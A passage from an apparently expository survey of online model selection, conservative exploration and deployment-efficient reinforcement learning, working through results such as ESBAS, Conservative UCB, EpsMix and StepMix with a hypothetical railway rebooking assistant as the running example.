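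- **Q\*bert.** For this Atari game, the portfolio contained six neural networks, two of each of three sizes. SSBAS lagged slightly behind the best network at first but ended with a better policy than any network trained alone. Laroche and Féraud ran this experiment only once and warn that the improvement may be due to chance. They also had to train all six networks in parallel.

### What the theory guarantees

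None of Laroche and Féraud's theorems establishes that ESBAS beats its best member. The theorems limit how much worse it can be.

One of them bounds the loss from not always picking the best policy available at the time. If the algorithms' final policies differ in value by a gap $\Delta$, this loss is of order

$$\frac{\log^2 T}{\Delta}$$

after $T$ episodes. A UCB1 bandit loses an amount of order $\log(2^\beta)/\Delta$ in epoch $\beta$, which is proportional to $\beta/\Delta$. There are about $\log_2 T$ epochs, and adding up their losses gives the square. Going from one million calls to two million raises the bound by only about 10%.

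This slow growth depends on the doubling, which soon becomes impractical because after five years of service, the next epoch lasts another five. If the railway retrains every month instead, the bandit starts again each time, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of months. That loss may still be acceptable. With 10,000 calls a month and a gap of 10 percentage points, UCB1 gives the worse policy roughly 170 calls each month and loses about 17 rebookings.

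If the gap shrinks as the algorithms learn, the bandit may be unable to detect it. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ between two policies takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ episodes, and an epoch that starts after $T$ episodes lasts only about $T$ episodes. Gaps of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ or less are therefore too small to detect. With 10,000 calls, that is about one percentage point. Missing such a gap loses at most about $\sqrt{T}$ rebookings, or 100 in this case, so this limit is not very serious.

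The comparison with the best algorithm running alone is much looser. For a portfolio of $K$ algorithms, the regret of ESBAS is at most

$$(3K+1)\,R^*\!\left(\frac{T}{3K}\right) + \text{the selection loss} + \text{a term of order } \log T,$$

where $R^*(t)$ is the best algorithm's own regret after $t$ episodes. With two algorithms, and a best algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the first term alone is almost three times that algorithm's regret.

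The proof also assumes that more data never make an algorithm worse on average, and that a dataset that is better for one algorithm is no worse for the others. Laroche and Féraud acknowledge that their experiments violated the second assumption. If it held, luck in training would not favour different algorithms in different runs.

The paper that introduced ESBAS also describes it as short-sighted. Its bandit maximises the return of the current epoch, so it may give most of the calls to a cautious policy that produces little useful data for training the algorithms.

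### Online model selection since then

Researchers now usually call this problem online model selection. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) gives a theoretical basis for the gain from luck in training. Earlier guarantees mostly compared a selector with its members' average performance, while this paper compares it with their performance in the same run. A selector can therefore have lower expected regret than any member.

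Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, tested this method, called D³RB, on deep reinforcement learning. It builds on a rule from *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020): pick the member with the smallest estimated regret so far. A member's regret is small if it performs well or has had few episodes, so the rule uses good members and also tries rarely used ones. D³RB estimates the regret of member $i$ as $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of episodes it has had, and doubles $d_i$ whenever the member's results are clearly worse than the estimate allows. The rule keeps these estimates roughly equal, so a member with twice the $d_i$ gets about a quarter as many episodes.

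D³RB chose among three network designs on four Atari games and matched, but did not beat, the best design trained alone. It gave the best design 41% to 58% of the episodes. Each design learned only from its own episodes, which may explain why the portfolio did no better. The results are averages over only three runs.

In another test, Afshar and Pacchiano compared six selectors for choosing among five learning rates for simulated robots. Plain UCB was ahead early but then levelled off, because it had settled on a learning rate that was best only at the start. D³RB and a closely related selector did best. ESBAS was not among the six, but its resets should protect it from this failure, since they discard the bandit's earlier results at every epoch.

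Afshar and Pacchiano also show how a portfolio of identical algorithms protects against failed training runs. If each run fails 20% of the time, three independent runs all fail only 0.8% of the time. But the upper bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of members, and they consider this growth a barrier to large portfolios.

They left the theory of sharing data between members for future work. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) takes up the question for bandit problems, where each choice is independent of the ones before. Its selector pools the results of all its members to estimate the rewards. The selector performed about as well as the best member, and consistently improved when the members also shared data. This supports the idea that members benefit from each other's data, though in a much simpler setting than a phone call with many steps.

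*AEL* (2026) provides some evidence from language-model agents. In a replay of five training runs, a bandit that chose among five policies earned more training reward than any fixed policy. The best policy in hindsight differed between runs, so committing to one in advance would have lost most of its advantage.

Selection can also beat the best member within a single batch if it takes the situation into account. Suppose one policy rebooks 80% of commuters and 50% of groups, another rebooks 60% of commuters and 70% of groups, and callers are split evenly between the two types. Both policies average 65%, but sending each caller to the better policy for her type gives 75%. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bandit to pick a policy based on the current situation. A simple linear selector averaged 82.1 points, compared with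 77.8 for a more flexible one, so a more complex selector isn't necessarily better.

### The cost of trying a bad policy

A bandit usually exposes far fewer users to a bad policy than a fixed share does. Out of 10,000 calls, a fixed share of 18% sends 1,800 to a policy that rebooks 10 percentage points fewer callers than the baseline. UCB1 sends that policy about 170 calls, and it sends about five to a policy that rebooks nobody.

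However, these figures are typical, not limits. Unlike a phased release with a ruin budget, UCB1 has no loss limit at which it stops trying a policy. With 20 candidates, each 10 points worse, it would give them almost 3,300 calls in total and lose about 330 rebookings. It would lose a similar number after the next reset.

Laroche and Féraud suggest keeping the old results for members whose policies never change. A safe baseline is such a member, so its record stays valid from one epoch to the next. In the negotiation game, when ESBAS reset the fixed policy's results, it lost 53 and 57 compared with the learner alone in two tests with a fixed policy worth 1.11. When it kept those results, it gained 19 with a fixed policy worth 1.09 and 16 with one worth 1.13.

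The bandit also needs each result to arrive before it assigns many more users. The railway knows at the end of a call whether it has rebooked the caller, but only learns next month whether she comes back. If it scores policies by their growth rate, it can't adjust the shares during the batch.

### Exploring with few messages

To support their claim about low bandwidth, Laroche and Tachet des Combes cite *Decentralized Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Féraud, Alami and Laroche, 2018). This paper studies many devices that jointly look for the best of several options without sending all their users' data to a server.

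Suppose the railway installs its assistant on ticket machines and wants to choose among ten opening questions. Each machine tests the questions on its own customers. A machine with weak evidence that a question is not among the best sends the others a vote against that question, and all machines drop it after enough votes. In the experiments, each device could be wrong with probability up to 90%, so a single vote revealed very little about its user. The probability that 28 independent votes are all wrong is at most $0.9^{28}$, or about 5%. Choosing among ten options takes at most 279 messages in total.

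Féraud and colleagues tested this on ten simulated options, three with average rewards of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and the rest with 0.1. One version needed a thousand to ten thousand times fewer messages than sharing every result. The test was fairly easy, because any option within 0.25 of the best counted as a success, including the one with an average reward of 0.5. The drawback of sending fewer messages is that the number of trials needed eventually grows in proportion to the number of devices. The method also assumes that each option is equally good for all users. When that assumption is wrong, it tends to find the option that suits the most frequent users.

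This method finds one good option from a fixed list, so it can't outperform the best option on that list. ESBAS gets its advantage from algorithms that retrain on all the episodes, which would still require the machines to send in their full records. They could do so once per epoch instead of after every customer, but the 279 messages cover only the choice between policies, so the training data would have to be sent in addition.

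## Can risk be limited without losing convergence to the best policy?

A method that departs from a safe policy only on good evidence may never collect that evidence. Suppose the railway's assistant always offers callers the next direct train, which rebooks 50% of them. Offering a choice of three trains would rebook 80%, but the assistant has never tried it. SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, copies the baseline wherever records are scarce, so it assigns the untried action a probability of zero, as the baseline does. Next month's logs contain another 10,000 calls in which the assistant offered the next direct train and none in which it offered a choice, so the next policy is the same. The company misses out on 3,000 rebookings a month for as long as the service runs. The safety guarantee still holds, because no new policy is worse than the baseline.

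A more powerful model doesn't solve this. In *SPIBB-DQN*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes apply the same principle to neural networks, and the trained policy still reproduces the baseline in rarely visited parts of the environment.

A little randomness in the baseline would end the deadlock. If the old assistant offered a choice of trains in 1% of calls, the logs would gain 100 records a month and reach even a threshold of 1,000 in ten months. Some theoretical guarantees rely on such randomness. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which the learner's expected loss relative to the baseline stays constant however long it runs. The result assumes that the baseline takes every action with positive probability, which the railway's assistant does not.

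Laroche and Tachet des Combes recommend a portfolio partly because it lets the operator keep exploring, but they do not say how much exploring is enough.

### A condition on the exploring share

The following condition comes from no published paper, but it takes only elementary probability to derive. Let $\kappa_\beta$ be the crowd in batch $\beta$, and let $w_\beta$ be the share that gets an exploring policy, one that tries the untested action. The expected number of exploring users over all batches is

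$$\sum_{\beta=1}^{\infty} w_\beta\,\kappa_\beta .$$

If this sum is finite, only finitely many callers ever get the exploring policy. The evidence about the choice of trains is then a finite list of successes and failures, which could have come from an action that rebooks 80% of callers or from one that rebooks 20%. No method can be certain to pick the right action in both cases, so the sum has to be infinite. If the company assigns callers independently, an infinite sum also guarantees that the trials never stop.

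But the share itself has to fall to zero. If the exploring policy earns $\Delta$ less reward per user than the best policy, giving it a constant share $w$ of users permanently lowers the average reward by $w\Delta$ per user. If the exploring policy rebooks 40% of callers and the best policy rebooks 80%, a constant share of 5% would lose the railway 200 rebookings a month, even after it had learned everything it needed.

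With a constant crowd of 10,000 callers, three schedules compare as follows:

| Exploring share in month $\beta$ | Exploring callers in ten years | Exploring callers without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60,000 | infinite, but the share never falls |
| 10% divided by $\beta$ | about 5,370 | infinite |
| 10% divided by $\beta^2$ | about 1,637 | about 1,645 |

Only the middle schedule meets both requirements. Dividing by the batch number is a slow enough reduction for the trials to continue forever, but they eventually stop if the divisor is the batch number squared.

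A growing crowd makes this much easier. If the railway starts with 10,000 callers a month and grows by 5% a month, it can use the exploring policy for 100 callers every month. After ten years it has about 3.5 million callers a month, and the exploring share has fallen to 0.003%, although the total number of trials keeps rising.

But if the crowd dies out, the sum is finite whatever the shares are, and learning ends. Exploring too much can cause this, so a limit on risk can protect learning. In the earlier example, the baseline multiplied the crowd by 1.05 per batch and a bad candidate halved it. Giving such a candidate more than 9.1% of callers pushes the overall growth rate below 1, so a company that kept its share at 10% would eventually lose its users, and with them its source of data.

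Endless trials are necessary for certainty, but not sufficient. Suppose the best policy depends on five choices in a row with ten options each, and the exploring policy picks at random. On average, one exploring call in 100,000 then follows the right sequence. Under the middle schedule in the table, the railway can expect the first such call after about $10^{43}$ months. The exploring policy also has to target what the company doesn't know, and the learning algorithm has to use the resulting data.

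For a single choice, the condition is stricter than most companies need. After 20 trials, the probability that an action that rebooks 80% of callers on average will have rebooked half or fewer is 0.3%. After 100 trials, it is less than one in 60 million. A company that accepts a tiny probability of permanently choosing the wrong action can stop after finitely many trials, and many of the algorithms with high-probability guarantees do this.

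### Paying for trials from a budget

Conservative exploration means learning new options while never falling far behind a known baseline. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced the version that later work builds on. Their example is a fictional company that is willing to lose at most 10% of its revenue compared with its existing website, at every moment and not just in the end. If the baseline earns $\mu_0$ per user and the option chosen for user $s$ earns $\mu_{I_s}$ on average, the requirement is

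$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction the company can afford to lose. The difference between the two sides is its budget.

Suppose the railway's baseline rebooks 70% of callers and $\alpha$ is 10%, so the company needs an average of at least 0.63 rebookings per call. Each call that the baseline handles adds 0.07 to the budget. An untested policy might rebook nobody, so trying it on one call can reduce the budget by up to 0.63. Nine baseline calls therefore add enough to the budget for one trial.

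Before every call, Conservative UCB, the algorithm Wu and colleagues propose, identifies the option that an ordinary UCB bandit would pick. It then calculates a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after trying that option. If that estimate is not negative, the option gets the call. Otherwise, the baseline does.

The algorithm also revalues past trials as evidence arrives. After 100 trials, the company may be confident that the new policy rebooks at least 50% of callers. Each of those trials then counts as a loss of 0.13 rebookings instead of 0.63, which frees 50 rebookings in the budget for further trials. Once the pessimistic estimate exceeds 63%, trials no longer use up the budget.

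A simpler approach would be to run the baseline until the budget covers the worst losses that a bandit could cause, and only then start learning. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret, the total reward lost by not having followed the best option from the start, by a factor of about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. For the railway, that is about 14. Conservative UCB only adds a term. With $K$ alternatives and $n$ users, its regret is at most of order

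$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the regret of an ordinary UCB bandit, and the second is the price of safety.

Limiting risk loses few rebookings overall because the railway eventually stops needing the baseline. If the trials fall 20 rebookings short of the 0.63 floor, about 286 baseline calls make up the shortfall. If the best policy rebooks 80% of callers, each of those calls loses 0.1 rebookings, for a total loss of about 29. Tightening the tolerance from 10% to 1% makes this loss roughly ten times as large. If the baseline is nearly optimal, the railway loses almost nothing by using it.

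Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, up to the logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can avoid the extra term in the worst case. The bound applies even if the company has to meet its target only on the last day. In simulations with a baseline worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, Conservative UCB with a 10% tolerance eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

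Later experiments gave similar results. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learners that offer two items at a time and observe which one the user prefers. One conservative learner had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart and never broke the limit. Staying with the baseline was also safe, but its regret was 3.5 times that of the conservative learner and kept growing in proportion to time.

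### A minimum for every episode

A budget that accumulates without limit gives weak protection to a service with large batches. After nine months on the baseline, the railway has saved up 6,300 rebookings. It could then give all 10,000 callers in the tenth month a policy that rebooks nobody and still meet its target, even though few of those callers would come back.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a variant that checks the budget only at fixed checkpoints, much like a monthly review. In the paper's tests, the budget was sometimes negative between checkpoints. Other work takes the opposite approach. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), for example, requires the expected reward to reach a set fraction of the baseline's in every round, so the learner can't use a surplus from earlier rounds to offset a later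 shortfall.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends such a requirement to tasks with several steps. With high probability, the policy in every episode must have an expected return of at least a floor $\gamma$. The paper gives two algorithms, EpsMix and StepMix, which combine the baseline with an exploring policy. The exploring policy is optimistic, meaning that it takes the actions that would be best if every uncertain estimate turned out as favourably as the data allow.

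EpsMix uses an episodic mixture. Before each episode, it calculates a lower confidence bound on each policy's return, $L_b$ for the baseline and $L_e$ for the exploring policy. There are three cases.

- If $L_e$ is at least $\gamma$, the exploring policy controls the episode.
- If only $L_b$ is at least $\gamma$, the algorithm draws one of the two policies, with a probability for the exploring policy that makes the average of the bounds exactly $\gamma$.
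- If neither bound reaches $\gamma$, the baseline controls the episode and the algorithm collects more data.

In the middle case, the exploring share is

$$w = \frac{L_b-\gamma}{L_b-L_e}.$$

With lower bounds of 0.9 for the baseline and 0.4 for the exploring policy, and a floor of 0.8, this gives the exploring policy $0.1/0.5$, or 20%, of calls. The share rises as the company learns. It is 33% when the exploring policy's bound reaches 0.6, 67% at 0.75, and 100% from 0.8 on.

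This rule solves the problem of the untried choice of trains. Suppose the company knows that its baseline rebooks 50% of callers and sets a floor of 45%. The untested policy's lower bound is zero, so the company uses it for $0.05/0.5$, or 10%, of callers. After one month, the company has used it for 1,000 callers and rebooked about 800 of them. A simple 99% lower bound is then about 75%, well above the floor, so the company can use the new policy for everyone in the second month. If all 1,000 trials had failed, the company would still have rebooked 45% of its callers.

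Like any random split of callers, EpsMix limits the company's risk but not the individual caller's, because its floor holds only on average over the random draw. In the example with a 20% share, a caller who gets the exploring policy may have an expected return of just 0.4.

StepMix uses a step mixture to apply the floor to the policy that actually runs. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few choices and the exploring policy after that. In a call with five choices, the lower bound might be 0.83 if the baseline makes the first three and 0.70 if it makes only the first two. These two policies differ only in how they make the third choice. With a floor of 0.8, StepMix lets the exploring policy make that choice with probability $0.03/0.13$, or 23%. The baseline always makes the first two choices and the exploring policy always makes the last two, so the company learns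 about the ends of calls before it experiments with their beginnings.

### What the floor costs

Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms keep above the floor with high probability and still approach the best policy. For StepMix, the regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{S}{\tau}\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of choices per episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $\Delta_0$ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, the distance between the baseline's return and the floor.

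The first term is the usual loss from learning without any constraint. The last is the extra loss from the safety constraint, and it does not grow with the number of episodes. For small tolerances it rises roughly with $1/\tau^2$, mostly because the company has to estimate a policy's return to within about $\tau$ to confirm that it is above a floor only $\tau$ away. That takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ episodes. Until then the company has to rely heavily on the baseline, and it loses up to $\Delta_0$ each time it uses it.

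Two earlier algorithms with a limit on every episode, OptPess-LP and DOPE, have bounds in which $1/\tau$ multiplies the term that grows with $K$. A tighter tolerance therefore adds an amount to their bounds that keeps growing with $K$, whereas it adds only a fixed amount to StepMix's bound.

That one-time loss can be very large. The paper's first experiment has only five situations, five actions and three steps. For a problem of that size, with an assumed gap of 0.2 and tolerance of 0.1, the bound drops below the regret of keeping the baseline only after about 170,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithms may do far better than the bound, but the theorem alone gives little assurance to a company with 10,000 callers a month.

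Li and colleagues also describe the loss from the safety constraint as nearly the lowest possible. Their upper bound has $1/\tau^2$ where the known lower bound has $1/(\tau(\tau+\Delta_0))$, which is smaller by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\tau$. This factor is 3 in the example above, but 21 if the tolerance is 0.01. The lower bound was also derived for the easier problem in which the company may save up a budget, so the true loss may lie anywhere between the two bounds.

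In the experiments, both algorithms found the optimal policy without going below the floor in any setting, and EpsMix found it slightly faster. An unconstrained learner also found it but fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor delayed convergence, and a better baseline improved returns throughout.

A second comparison shows how a safe algorithm can fail to learn. On a problem with four situations, two actions and three steps, all four algorithms respected the limit. DOPE left the baseline first but explored inefficiently and had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP stayed on the baseline for the whole experiment, so its regret grew linearly. Its guarantee of eventual learning still held, but it did not gather enough evidence to try another policy. These results are averages over ten runs on tiny random problems, so they show that the failure can happen but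 not how common it is.

Li and colleagues show that a company without a known baseline can learn one from old logs if it has on the order of $H^5SA/\bar\tau^2$ recorded episodes, where $\bar\tau$ is half the old policy's distance from the floor. For the first test problem with $\bar\tau = 0.1$, that would be about 600,000 episodes. In practice, 5,000 to 8,000 were enough for both algorithms to work about as well as with a known baseline.

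The theory covers small problems with a finite list of situations, and the algorithms update after every episode. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends it to larger problems by assuming that rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. With monthly updates, the safety part of the EpsMix argument still holds, because a share that the company calculates from past data remains valid while both policies stay fixed. The regret part doesn't apply directly, because a company that has to wait until the end of the month will keep running some trials after it has enough evidence to stop them.

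How steadily an algorithm enforces a limit also affects its regret. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) describes a method for choosing among several controllers, which is similar to choosing from a portfolio. In one benchmark its final regret was 57, compared with 94 and 88 for two other methods with the same constraint. The other two exceeded the limit at first, which kept their early regret low. They then repeatedly overcorrected by becoming too cautious, which added to their regret each time.

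### How many rounds of retraining does it take?

When each user involves a single choice, a policy can learn well with few updates. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that a bandit needs only on the order of $\log\log T$ batches to keep its regret near $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ users, which is about as good as updating after every user.

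A rough calculation shows why so few batches are enough. After $t$ users, the error in the estimates is about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so running the option that looks best until user $t'$ loses about $t'/\sqrt{t}$. Keeping this loss at $\sqrt{T}$ gives $t' = \sqrt{Tt}$. For a million users, the batches should end after about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 users, and a fifth batch can cover the rest. The railway would take more than eight years to serve a million callers, so monthly retraining is more frequent than a single choice requires.

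Longer episodes require more deployments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many times a company has to deploy a new policy before it can find a nearly optimal one, a number they call the deployment complexity. Each deployment may collect a large batch of data, but the batch size may grow only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem. They assume that episodes have $H$ steps and that rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ features.

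The company needs on the order of $dH$ deployments in the worst case if every deployed policy has to be deterministic, but only about $H$ if it may deploy any policy, including a mixture. For a call with five choices and 20 features, that is roughly 100 months versus five. The algorithm that achieves the lower number deploys an episodic mixture of deterministic policies. Mixing policies therefore reduces the number of deployments, which is probably the strongest theoretical argument for learning with a portfolio.

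A mixture needs fewer batches because it can contain a policy for each of the roughly $d$ independent things to learn at each step. In the worst case, a deterministic policy reveals about one of them per batch.

Mixing can't remove the dependence on $H$, because the company has to know how to reach a late stage before it can experiment there. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment in stages, where patients refuse to continue if an early stage works badly, so the doctors learn little about the later ones. Larger batches help only a little. In the paper's lower bound, a deployment of $N$ episodes can explore on the order of $\log_d(NH)$ further steps. Raising $N$ from 10,000 to a million in the example increases this from 3.6 to 5.1.

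These results describe how the number of rounds grows and are not suitable for companies' planning. One version of the deterministic algorithm requires a batch of order $H^5d^{3.6}\varepsilon^{-2.4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. With $H = 5$ choices, $d = 20$ features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 38 billion calls per batch. The mixture algorithm's batch size is also polynomial, and it grows further if some features are hard to reach.

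The exploring mixture also has no safety floor. Huang and colleagues leave open how to combine safety with few deployments. A company could run the mixture on a tenth of its callers and keep the rest on the baseline, but it would then need batches ten times as large to collect as much data from the mixture. If the service has a fixed number of callers a month, each batch would take longer to collect.

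*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) addresses a version of this problem for new items that have never been recommended. Its method, DEPSUE, updates the policy a few times, starting with cautious policies. If these exceed the safety threshold by a wide margin, later ones may depart further from known behaviour. This applies Wu and colleagues' budget to whole deployments, and it has the same weakness, since good results for this month's users allow more risk for next month's.

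### An exploring policy beside an exploiting one

Two years after proposing portfolios for the multi-batch setting, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, built an algorithm from a portfolio of two policies, one that only exploits what the program has learned and one that only explores. The algorithm runs them as an episodic mixture, using the exploring policy for a trajectory with probability $\epsilon_t$ and the exploiting policy otherwise.

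Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small adjustments, have a problem that more data alone does not solve. They normally adjust the policy in each situation in proportion to how often the current policy gets there. If the policy has learned to avoid a situation, the adjustments there become very small, even when the better action is known. For example, an assistant that hands callers to a clerk at the first difficulty would hardly improve at handling difficulties.

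Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that, with exact knowledge of the values, such a method converges to an optimal policy if and only if the adjustments for every situation add up to infinity:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\eta_t\,d_t(s)=\infty \quad \text{for every situation } s,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the learning step and $d_t(s)$ is the weight on situation $s$. When the program has to learn the values from experience, it also has to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Endless trials are then only half of what it needs, because the algorithm must also keep training on their results.

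The algorithm therefore stores the two policies' experience separately and sets how much to train on each. In the tests, it worked best to draw half of the training examples from the exploring policy's data throughout, even when that policy rarely ran. So if only 1% of a company's calls last month were exploratory, they can still make up more than 1% of its training examples.

The main test was a chain of ten positions. At each position, the program could stop and take a modest reward or move on towards a larger reward at the far end. Stopping immediately was worth 80% as much as going all the way. Ordinary policy-gradient methods learned to stop and never recovered, even with a bonus for random behaviour, while every version of the two-policy algorithm found the end of the chain. All the methods succeeded on random problems where any policy eventually reaches every state, so separating the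 two policies helps most when a good option takes several unrewarded steps to reach.

The experiments compared two schedules for the exploring policy, $\epsilon_t = 100/t$ and $\epsilon_t = 10/\sqrt{t}$. Both sum to infinity, as the condition on exploring shares requires. At $t = 10{,}000$, the exploring policy has a probability of 1% under the first schedule and 10% under the second. The faster decline was enough to solve the chain, and it brought performance closer to the optimum. The slower decline did worse only because the exploring policy still controlled many trajectories, and its exploiting policy was just as good.

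With neural networks, the algorithm reached the maximum score in a grid of four rooms, though it took longer on some of the ten runs. The competing methods did not reach that score. Laroche and Tachet des Combes call this a proof of concept. They did not complete a formal proof of convergence for a program that learns from samples, but they are convinced their argument holds.

Their exploring policy ignores the reward and looks for whatever the program has seen least. That does no harm on a grid, but an assistant that asks unusual questions just because they are unusual would serve a caller who wants to get home badly. The optimistic policy in EpsMix is a better choice for people because it tries only actions that could still be the best. A purely exploring policy has no such limit, so the company should assume a lower bound of zero on its rebooking rate. With a baseline that rebooks 70%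 of callers and a floor of 68%, the EpsMix rule would then allow it a share of just under 3%.
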